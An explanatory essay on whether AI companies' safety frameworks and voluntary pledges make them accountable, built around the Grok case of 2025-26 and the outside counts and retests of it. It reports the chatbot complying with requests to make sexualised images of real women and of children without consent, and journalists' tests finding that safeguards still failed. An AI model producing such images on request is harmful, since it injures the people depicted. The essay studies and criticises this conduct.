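# Do AI companies' safety frameworks and cooperation with governments make them accountable for harm done with their products?

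## What is accountability, and which promises do AI companies make?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make many public promises about safety. They publish documents on the severe risks they test for, set rules for their customers, sign joint pledges at the invitation of governments, and let government institutes examine their models. Most of this is voluntary. It may make the next model safer, but that is different from making a company answer for harm that people do with a product already on sale. The difference became clear in the winter of 2025-26, when people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent and post them on the social network X.

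### Accountability as a relation

Much of the writing on AI borrows its definition of accountability from the study of public administration. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question that explanation and judge it, and the actor may face consequences.

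Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, but the scheme also applies fairly easily to companies. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats developers, manufacturers and users of AI systems as the actor, and courts, supervisors and auditors as the forum. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, is stricter. It holds that accountability exists only if an actor, a forum, standards, a process for explaining and some implication for the actor are all present.

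Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of a sanction. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens included it, arguing that without it, being held to account would be no different from handing out information. But he accepted fairly mild consequences, such as bad publicity or having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, as well as fines and damages awards. The obligation to give an account can also be self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. So a promise with no legal force could count if a particular person or body can ask the company to explain itself and the company feels obliged to do so, but an account given whenever the company likes, to nobody in particular, does not count.

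The word is also used more loosely, as a compliment to an organisation that is open, fair or conscientious. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue. He cites a survey of bills before the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, which found the word in 50 to 70 titles per two-year term. Most of those bills hardly used it again, let alone defined it. A company can claim this virtue for itself, but accountability as a relation requires a second party, and an outsider can check whether one exists.

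Accountability is easy to confuse with transparency, responsibility and liability. Transparency is disclosure. A developer that publishes a model card, a summary of how it trained and tested a model, is transparent, but publishing the card doesn't give anyone a right to question the developer. Responsibility involves duties assigned in advance, such as an engineer's job of keeping an image filter working. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise remedy it. A company can resolve a liability without explaining what happened, for example by settling a lawsuit on confidential terms. A chief executive who is questioned in public by a parliamentary committee has given an account, even if the company owes nobody any money.

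### Four things a company can point to

A safety framework (also called a frontier safety framework) is a document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches certain thresholds. The company writes the framework and can change it. Frameworks are public, but their readers are mostly officials, researchers and other developers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence commissioned by governments, counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Frameworks were voluntary at first, but some jurisdictions, including California, have since passed laws that set requirements about them, so how binding a framework is now depends on where the company operates.

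A usage policy sets the rules for what customers may do with a product, and it usually forms part of the terms of service. The company writes it and the customer accepts it, often without reading it. The policy is binding, but mainly on the customer. If a customer breaks the rules, the company may close the account, and Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies frequently do this to accounts used for crime. A stranger whose photograph the customer uploads is not a party to the contract.

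Voluntary commitments are public pledges, often joint, that no law requires a company to make. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries committed to publishing safety frameworks, and in December 2024 an industry alliance in China released pledges by 17 companies there. Companies usually work out the text with their hosts, for an audience of the public, the press and other governments. A company that breaks its pledge mainly risks damage to its reputation.

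Under a testing agreement, a company lets a government body examine a model, sometimes before release. The best-known of these bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The company and the agency negotiate the terms, and outsiders usually see an announcement or selected results rather than the agreement itself. The agreement may well bind both sides on access and confidentiality, but it does not usually require the company to withhold or fix a model because of what the testers found.

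### Five questions to ask of a promise

Anyone who wants to know whether one of these promises creates accountability can ask:

1. Does the promise cover the harm?
2. Can an outsider check whether the company kept it?
3. Who may demand an explanation?
4. What follows a breach?
5. Does the victim get anything?

Bovens's definition supplies all of these except the one about the victim. If a regulator questions a company, finds against it and fines it, the relation has every element he requires, even if the fine goes to the treasury and the image stays online. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) gives one reason to ask about the victim anyway. It reads Bovens as saying that a person harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always belongs in the forum, with the power to demand explanations. Asking what the victim gets goes beyond explanations to removal of the image, compensation or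 an order to stop.

Coverage comes first on the list because the rest depends on it. An audited and enforceable promise about biological weapons doesn't help a woman whose holiday photograph a stranger has turned into a fake nude with AI. Safety frameworks also differ from accountability in their timing. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires an actor to explain itself after the event, whereas a safety framework mostly describes what a company will do before a release. Bovens allows that the two connect, because an actor that expects questions later tends to behave differently now, but this only works if the actor does expect them.

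### The harm, and whether a company could see it coming

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person that somebody makes or shares without that person's consent, whether with a camera or software. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also includes threats to make or share such images for money. A nudification tool is an app or feature that can turn a single ordinary photograph of someone into a nude or sexualised one in a few minutes.

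Sexual images of children are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) states that this includes images that AI generated or altered. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) gives three reasons to reject the argument that a wholly synthetic image has no victim: the model may have learned from photographs of real abuse, its output may resemble an identifiable child, and offenders use fabricated images to groom and blackmail children.

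Harassment with synthetic media, meaning images, video or audio that AI made or altered, is a wider category that includes non-sexual material. Bengio and colleagues mention fake scenes of drug use circulated to ruin someone's reputation, and fabricated pictures used for bullying, often of children.

Research on how fabricated intimate images affect people is still limited, but it consistently points to harm. In *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Australian adults in June 2024 who had been targeted with such images. They described anxiety, depression, shame and fear for their jobs. One woman, whose fabricated images had appeared on a fake subscription page in her name, found that one of her managers had followed the page and thought it was her side job. Much of this matches what earlier studies found about real intimate photographs, but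 people targeted with fabricated images also have to prove that the pictures are false. Several of the women did not know how they would convince an employer or a police officer. Interviews with 15 people from a survey panel can show what the harm is like, but not how common it is.

Estimates of how many people have been victims of sexual deepfakes vary widely. Flynn and colleagues cite studies of adults with victimisation rates from 1.8% (about one person in 55) to 14.1%, and surveys of young people in which 6% and 36.3% reported it. Differences in samples and methods make these results hard to compare, and nobody has a firm rate. For children, the best-documented estimate is probably UNICEF's, which comes from household surveys of about 1,000 internet-using 12- to 17-year-olds in each of 11 countries. Scaled up to the population, the answers imply that at least 1.2 million children in those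 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year.

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the company's position could have expected that kind of harm from what the company was doing. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a legal article on injuries that AI agents cause, describes US courts considering foreseeability at three stages of a negligence case: when they ask whether the defendant owed a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the injury. In one ruling on an AI application, summarised by the legal blog AI Laws, the court asked whether the defendants had created a foreseeable "zone of risk" and whether they could control it.

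Whether a company could have foreseen a harm depends heavily on how broadly the harm is described. The victim will say that an image editor without limits is bound to be used to undress people, while the company will say that it could not have predicted the particular user, photograph and prompt. Courts also differ on misuse by third parties, and some hold a company liable only if the misuse was especially easy to foresee.

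Sexualised images seem to meet even that demanding version. Ding and colleagues recount that Reddit users were making nude face-swaps of celebrities in December 2017, and that an early undressing app, DeepNude, had more than 95,000 active users. A company that released an image generator to the public in 2025 had eight years of such examples. It could hardly argue that the misuse was a surprise, though it might still argue that its safeguards, the filters and other measures that limit misuse, were reasonable.

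### Who is in the chain

Several parties stand between a trained model and the person in the picture. A developer trains the model, and an app maker, which may be another company, builds the website or chatbot people use to access it. The user chooses the photograph and types the request, and a platform carries the resulting images. The victim often has no dealings with any of them. Ding and colleagues list 11 kinds of technology involved, including training datasets, app stores, search engines, hosting services and payment processors. Even peripheral firms can matter. MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes with over 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025 because a service provider, still unidentified, had cut it off.

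With this many parties, the developer can blame the app maker's settings, the app maker can blame the user, and the platform can say that it takes images down when people report them. Bovens discusses the same difficulty inside large organisations as "the problem of many hands", where outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. One remedy is to treat the organisation as a single actor and leave it to sort out the blame internally. That suits the Grok case unusually well, since the model, the chatbot and the social network all had the same owner. It helps less with a nudification app whose maker owns neither the model it runs on nor the platform it advertises on.

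US state legislatures have mostly targeted users. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on such images and found five that explicitly target the technology companies. Yet users seldom seem to be punished. None of the perpetrators interviewed for Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* had faced legal consequences, and victims described little or no recourse, even after going to the police. The interviews were few and all Australian, but the result is more discouraging because Australia has comparatively advanced laws on the subject.

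### Should the rules be voluntary?

A company can change a voluntary policy in an afternoon, whereas the only US federal statute aimed at AI-made intimate images dates from May 2025, more than seven years after the Reddit face-swaps, and came into effect a year later. Developers also know their own systems better than officials do, and Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers have limited access to information about how companies test and monitor for new risks. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof leaves people exposed. A voluntary framework can change as the evidence comes in. Heavy liability might also discourage developers from looking for risks they would then have to disclose.

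But a company that writes its own promise also chooses what the promise covers. Bengio and colleagues find that existing safety frameworks give NCII less emphasis than other risks. They also find no standardised external audit of whether companies follow their frameworks, and no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. If a breach comes to light, a voluntary promise usually carries no penalty, and the company may simply revise the text. The speed of voluntary promises is also a weak argument for them if companies don't use it, and companies could have acted during the years in which Congress passed nothing. According to a count that Ding and colleagues cite, in 2026 Google's app store still offered 55 apps that could undress women in photographs and Apple's offered 47. Both companies removed dozens of them after press coverage, an informal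 consequence of the kind Bovens allows for, but by then people had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times.

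## What happened when Grok was used to undress people, and how was it measured?

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2023. People can use it privately on its own website and app. Since December 2024 they have also been able to use it publicly on X by mentioning @Grok in a post, and it replies in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain why Grok on X was easier to abuse than earlier tools. Someone who wanted a sexualised fake of a real person used to have to find a tool, upload a photograph, make the picture in private and then post it somewhere else. On X the photograph was often already in the thread, and Grok published the result as a reply.

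The company was still called xAI during the events of that winter, but it has since changed its name twice. xAI, which already owned X, merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX early in 2026 and became SpaceXAI five months later (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) links the second change to President Donald Trump's call for people to use the term "Super Intelligence".

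### From "spicy mode" to the edit button

Grok's first image tool, released in August 2024, lacked most of the safeguards that had become standard in the industry, according to the Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*. In August 2025, xAI gave Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, a "spicy mode" that let users make adult content, including full nudity.

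On 15 August, fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America asked regulators to investigate Imagine. They quoted an xAI employee who had said it could "do nudity" and make realistic videos of people. Winters (2026) writes in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* that Imagine was then part of a separate app, which made it somewhat harder to use a photograph of a real person.

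Most of that friction disappeared in December. According to the timeline in Harrison Dupré's *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (2026), Musk announced on 24 December that X users could edit images and videos with Grok. They could alter a picture somebody else had posted without that person's consent or knowledge. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* dates the launch to 29 December, so the feature may have reached users over several days.

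Requests to undress people were already increasing in December, and they rose sharply in the last days of the month. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, thought the trend might have begun with adult performers asking Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as marketing. Other users almost immediately asked for similar pictures of women who had never agreed to it. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026).

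Some of the women in the pictures were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary users of X. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, described some images that suggested physical assault and an altered photograph that put a Holocaust survivor in a swastika bikini. In *Grok Unleashed* (2026), Bouchaud, a researcher at the European non-profit AI Forensics, documented cases in which teenagers posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request to Grok, strangers replied with sexual requests about the same pictures, and Grok complied.

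### How the company responded

On 1 January, in reply to a user's complaint, an xAI employee said the team was looking into tightening the safeguards. The next day the @Grok account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Gold notes in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that Grok wrote such posts when users prompted it, though many people took this one as an admission by the company. A chatbot's apology is weak evidence of what anyone at xAI knew or intended. It also isn't an account in Bovens's sense, because it didn't come from a person who could answer further questions.

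Musk first reacted on 2 January with a laughing emoji. On 3 January he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's safety account added that X removed illegal content, suspended accounts and worked with law enforcement. Both statements were about users' conduct, and neither mentioned changing the product. Meanwhile, victims were reporting images to X, and many told Fortune (2026) that they got no answer and that the pictures stayed up.

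In the short run the affair seems to have been good for business. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on 6 January that the network had just had the highest engagement in its history, though he did not mention the images. Daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December, according to figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower in Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation. The publicity may have caused only part of this growth. Still, user numbers rose during the bad publicity for at least some weeks, which is a reason to doubt that such publicity will discipline a company.

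X imposed the first restriction on 8 or 9 January (sources differ, perhaps because of time zones), limiting image generation by the @Grok account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that verified users accounted for 22% of Grok's images on X before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. The number of images fell a lot, but subscribers could still ask for the same things, and critics accused X of charging for the abuse instead of stopping it. People who didn't pay could still use Grok's own website and app. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January.

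On 14 January X announced, in a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré, that it had put technical measures in place to stop the @Grok account from altering photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. It said the measures applied to all users worldwide, including subscribers. X also said that it and xAI would use geoblocking, which switches a feature off according to the user's location, to stop people from making such images wherever they were illegal. The worldwide promise therefore covered only the @Grok account on X, while the promise for Grok's other services depended on local law. X didn't list the places where it considered such images illegal.

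CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026), a CNN story from the same day, reported that researchers and CNN had noticed changes in the account's responses over the preceding days. In March xAI restricted Imagine to paying subscribers on the Grok website and app as well.

### Could xAI have seen it coming?

Any developer of an image generator in 2025 knew about face-swaps and undressing apps, and there was also considerable evidence about Grok in particular. In June 2025 a post on X pointing out that the chatbot was responding to requests to undress women got more than 27 million views. The consumer groups' request followed in August. In September Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025) summarised a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with more than 30 current and former xAI workers. Twelve of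 them said they had come across large amounts of explicit material while training Grok, including users' requests for AI-made sexual abuse material of children. In November the technology publication The Information reported that staff at X feared Grok's image tool would spread illegal or harmful pictures. xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, which strongly suggests that someone at the company had considered the possibility of such misuse.

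The August request is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerned a separate app with some built-in obstacles to misuse, and the groups did not predict a button that would work on anybody's photograph in a public feed. But this difference probably reflects worse on xAI, because the company had heard the objection and then released a version that was easier to misuse.

Former and current employees have made more serious allegations. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. A person who worked on Grok's image generator said requests to undress someone had been common since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok carried out about 90% of them. One of Gold's sources said Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions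 on Imagine at a meeting he held shortly before the flood. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports a lawsuit by a former engineer, Devin Kim, who alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 ahead of a presentation to its leaders about safety problems.

Reports differ on the size of xAI's safety team. Two of the Washington Post's sources said it had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens doing similar work. Herald Business reports that it had about six in late 2025 and has shrunk since. Both could be true if the team grew during the year, or if the sources counted different people as members. In the weeks before the flood, three people who had worked on safety or model behaviour, including the head of product safety, announced that they were leaving. One former employee said there was "zero safety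 whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

Most of these sources are anonymous, and some were unhappy when they left the company. xAI has not answered their claims in detail. CNN got an automatic email reading "Legacy Media Lies", and Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Washington Post's detailed questions. Musk said publicly that some of the departures were part of a restructuring meant to make the company faster. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, which fits the claim that the team had been too small but doesn't prove it.

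Musk also said in Grok's defence that it would refuse to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes lead to unexpected results, and that the company fixed such bugs immediately. But AI Forensics found that users didn't need to get around any safeguard, since plain requests worked. Musk's other statement, that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", is harder to assess. Most of the counts of child images include children in swimwear or underwear, so his statement could be true of X even if the counts of sexualised images are correct. But the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes sexual images of children, said that people had used the standalone Grok app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

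xAI might still argue that nobody could have predicted the scale. There is something to this, because it took a public feed, a holiday week and a joke by the owner to turn an existing abuse into a craze. But courts ask about the kind of harm, and the kind was familiar. The argument also loses its force after the first few days. By 3 January at the latest Musk and X's safety account were discussing illegal images made with Grok, so from then on the company knew about the harm and no longer had to foresee it. The feature stayed open to every X user for at least five more days, in a period when Grok was posting almost half a million images a day on average.

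It could have acted sooner. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that developers can build safeguards that scan a picture for children and make the model more cautious, but said these cost money, take time, and sometimes lead the model to refuse innocent requests. X's usual method of finding sexual images of children was less useful here because it compares uploads with a database of known illegal images, which doesn't include pictures Grok has just made.

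### Counting the images

xAI has not said how many sexualised images Grok made, so the available numbers come from outsiders who collected posts on X.

Bouchaud published first, on 5 January. On 2 January he had collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok and 20,000 images that the account had generated, all from 25 December to 1 January and neither set filtered by content. The posts included mentions of any kind, although later accounts, including AI Forensics' own policy brief, describe them all as requests for images. A language model classified at least a quarter of them as image requests. More than 95% of the mentions were replies to other posts, and nearly all of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. That is consistent with people asking for pictures of others, although a mention could also be a question about the news.

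Bouchaud classified the 20,000 images with a small version of Gemini, Google's AI model. It labelled 53% of them as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A check of 100 images by hand gave about the same proportions, though a sample of that size can easily be off by ten percentage points. The model also labelled 2% of the images, about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or under. Many news reports quoted this figure, but it includes 18-year-olds and fully dressed children. Bouchaud went through those images by hand and found 30 of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire. He also warned against generalising beyond the posts he had collected, most of which date from before the peak.

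The best-known figure, an estimated 3 million sexualised images, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly on X. An image counted as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the period as 29 December to 9 January, which is 12 days, but CCDH reported 11. Conger and colleagues and Siddiqui and colleagues both give 8 January as the end date, which matches CCDH's 11 days and its rate of one sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds.

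The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's results. CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images (64.98%) as sexualised. It multiplied that share by the total of about 4.62 million images to estimate that 3,002,712 were sexualised. It classed 101 images (0.505%) as sexualised images of likely children, which gives an estimate of 23,338 by the same method.

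Because CCDH looked at a sample, chance alone will have made its estimate slightly too high or too low. The usual measure of this is the standard error, where p is the share in the sample and n is the number of images sampled:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0034

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 0.66 percentage points here. For 4.62 million images, that is a margin of about 31,000 either way, so the interval runs from 2.97 to 3.03 million. The same formula gives a margin of about 4,500 for the images of children, and an interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. This margin is much larger in proportion, at almost a fifth of the estimate, because the estimate is based on only 101 images.

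### What the margin of error leaves out

These intervals are based on the assumption that CCDH classified every image correctly. CCDH used an AI classifier and put its F1 score at 95%. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged images that really belong in the category, with recall, the share of images in the category that the classifier flags. The true number is the flagged number multiplied by precision and divided by recall. With an F1 score of 95%, the classifier could have caught every image in the category but been wrong about nearly 10% of those it flagged, in which case the true number would be about 2.7 million. If it was instead right about every image it flagged but missed nearly 10% of the category, the true number would be about 3.3 million. Classification errors could therefore shift the estimate by about 300,000 in either direction, ten times as much as sampling.

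Mistakes matter even more for a rare category. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in 400 images as showing a sexualised child, a sample of 20,000 would contain 50 false cases, half of CCDH's total. A spokesperson told South West Londoner that CCDH had reviewed the sample manually, which should have removed the obvious errors. But a reviewer still has to guess a person's age from an artificial picture.

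CCDH's definition of a sexual image probably matters more than any of this. Many people would not call a picture of a woman in a swimsuit sexual, but a stranger may have made it from her work photograph. CCDH's criteria describe the picture and don't cover consent, so its 3 million images include performers' pictures of themselves, joke pictures of men in bikinis, and possibly pictures of people who don't exist. The same person may also appear in hundreds of images. The figure is therefore not a count of victims or of non-consensual images, although the general pattern of strangers' replies suggests that a large share were non-consensual.

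The count is too low in other respects. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) says that the total covers images Grok posted publicly on X, so it leaves out the often more explicit material people made privately on the website or app. A test based on clothing and sexual poses also misses some kinds of abuse. AI Forensics gives the example of an AI-altered picture that removes a Muslim woman's hijab.

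Other groups counted in other ways, and their results look further apart than they really are:

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | 29 December to 8 January | Men, women or children in sexual positions, revealing clothing or sexual-looking fluid | 65% of 20,000 images, scaled up to 3.0 million |
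| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women only | At least 41%, scaled up to 1.8 million |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and a second to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They analysed 525,000 images, 26 times as many as CCDH, so sampling error can't explain the gap between the Times's 41% and CCDH's 65%. The gap must come mainly from what each group counted and how strictly, and the Times described its own estimate as conservative. Their estimates of the total number of images are similar, at 4.4 million in nine days for the Times and 4.6 million in 11 days for CCDH.

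Oh's count, from Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), comes to about 161,000 images a day, well below CCDH's average of 273,000. But TechSpot (2026) quotes Oh saying 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, a higher share than anyone else found. The lower count and the higher share are compatible only if Oh's collection missed many of the posts or the day it covered was unusually quiet. Copyleaks's early estimate for 31 December, roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, is lower still, but Copyleaks called it conservative and it covered only the images the company was watching.

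Even with these reservations, it seems safe to assume that Grok made at least a million sexualised images of women in under two weeks. The Times would have to be wrong about almost half of the images it counted for the true number to be below a million. MrDeepFakes hosted about 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work than a picture, but the difference is still very large.

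### Did the fix work?

The new filter worked to a considerable extent on the @Grok account. AI Forensics repeated its collection on 13 and 14 January and found that less than 10% of the images showed people in minimal attire, down from about half at the turn of the year. This is the best before-and-after comparison available, because the same group did both counts. But X had limited the feature to subscribers between the two counts, so different people were requesting images, and users may also have lost interest. The share would have fallen somewhat even without a new filter.

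CBS News tested the promise on 26 January, 12 days after X made it. With a reporter's consent, colleagues asked Grok to put the reporter in a transparent bikini, and it did so in both the free Grok app and the Grok tool for verified users on X. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) says that this worked from Britain and when the testers made their connection appear to come from Belgium or the United States. The test was valid even with the reporter's consent because X had promised to stop such edits of all real people, and Grok replied that it didn't know who was in the picture or whether they had agreed. xAI sent the same automatic reply about the media when CBS News asked for comment.

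Reuters ran a larger test, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the US and UK gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, but not for full nudity or sex acts. They often added that the person had not consented. Grok produced such images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. In 17 of the 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the purpose was to degrade the person.

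With so few attempts, the fall from 82% to 67% could well be chance rather than progress. X and xAI did not say whether they had changed anything between the two rounds. Reuters also put identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and none of them produced an image. General-purpose chatbots could therefore be built to refuse these requests in January 2026, which counts against any claim that the problem was technically impossible to solve.

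Reuters also found that the public @Grok account was no longer producing such images at the earlier rate. Both findings can be true because X's worldwide promise covered only that account. Even if X keeps that promise perfectly, it doesn't protect a woman whose colleague makes such a picture in private and passes it round the office. CBS News' result is more awkward for the company, because part of that test was done on X itself, and X and xAI had promised to block such images wherever they were illegal. The test couldn't settle whether a bikini picture was illegal in each of the places CBS tested.

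AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the "overwhelming" majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, as Euronews (2026) also reported. It gave the French authorities material that appeared to show minors. AI Forensics does not explain in its brief how it selected the conversations, so the findings are good evidence that such material existed after the announcement but cannot reliably show how common it was.

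### Two months later, and five

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology made the most careful measurement of what happened after the block. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they used ten accounts to read Grok's public replies page at random times of day. They collected about 2 million conversations, including 51,477 in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model examined the 50,041 whose images were still available and flagged 2,643 in which someone appeared to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and got one. A human annotator reviewed all the flagged cases and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations examined. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and without them the figure is 2.94%.

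Comparing the 65% and 3% figures doesn't show how much the fix reduced the problem, because CCDH counted any image that looked sexualised, whereas Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person and a picture that fulfilled it. Their stricter test would have given a lower figure in early January too, though nobody knows how much lower. They couldn't verify consent, so they inferred it from whether users wrote about the person as themselves or as somebody else. They used only one annotator for the flagged cases, to spare others from seeing the material. The 1,436 conversations with missing pictures may include more cases, since X may have removed some of those pictures for breaking its rules.

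Even so, 3% is too high for a feature that was supposed to be blocked. The cases turned up throughout the five weeks, and on one day the share passed 6%. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, but the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of them. A company that can see which account makes each request could presumably have found those nine users easily.

In June 2026 WIRED found explicit, photorealistic images of famous women among Grok Imagine's public creations. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that xAI took down the links WIRED had found. Some of the images may have been made before the block, in which case xAI's failure was to keep hosting them without searching for them. Similarly, CCDH found that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on 15 January, a day after X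 declared zero tolerance for such material.

### What outside testing can prove

If the company has said that it blocks certain images for all users, a single tester who gets one is enough to contradict it, so even a test as small as CBS News's matters. Repeating the test in other countries, on other days and with other accounts makes it harder for the company to dismiss the result as a fluke or an old bug.

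Failed attempts prove much less, because chatbots can answer the same request differently from one time to the next and Reuters often couldn't tell why it got no picture. Sometimes it got an error message or no response, and Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. The cause of a failure may be a filter, a technical fault or a change that applies only to the tester's account or country. The reporters also chose the requests themselves, so the 82% success rate they found doesn't measure what share of the images Grok made in ordinary use that week were abusive.

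Studies of public posts, by contrast, can estimate how common the images are, but they include only pictures that Grok produced. Fontana and colleagues therefore can't tell whether 1,526 successful requests were most of the attempts or the few that got through after the filter blocked tens of thousands. A retest can't show why Grok's behavior changed, or whether anyone at xAI decided to change it. xAI could answer both questions from its own records of requests, refusals and updates.

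Outsiders also depend on the company for access. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the organisation AlgorithmWatch on this kind of abuse. X sued CCDH in 2023 over how it collected data from the platform for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026, when CCDH published its count of Grok's images.

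## Do the companies' safety frameworks cover this kind of harm?

xAI had a safety framework throughout the Grok affair. It dated a new version 30 December 2025, one day into the period in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok posted 3 million sexualised images. The new version contained no rule about such images. xAI's competitors leave them out of their frameworks too, mostly because they wrote these documents with much rarer and larger disasters in mind.

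### How a framework works

Most frameworks have the same five parts. The company chooses its risk domains, the areas in which it thinks a model could contribute to severe harm. For each domain, it sets capability thresholds, the abilities that would lead it to treat a model as dangerous. It tests new models against those thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company adds safeguards, and then someone decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

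In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took its model Astra through these steps for cybersecurity, where its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a Critical model can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. After its first tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then expanded its testing, paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards.

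OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, describes the tests as proxies. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it, so OpenAI also uses expert testers and outside evaluations. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to draw out more capability.

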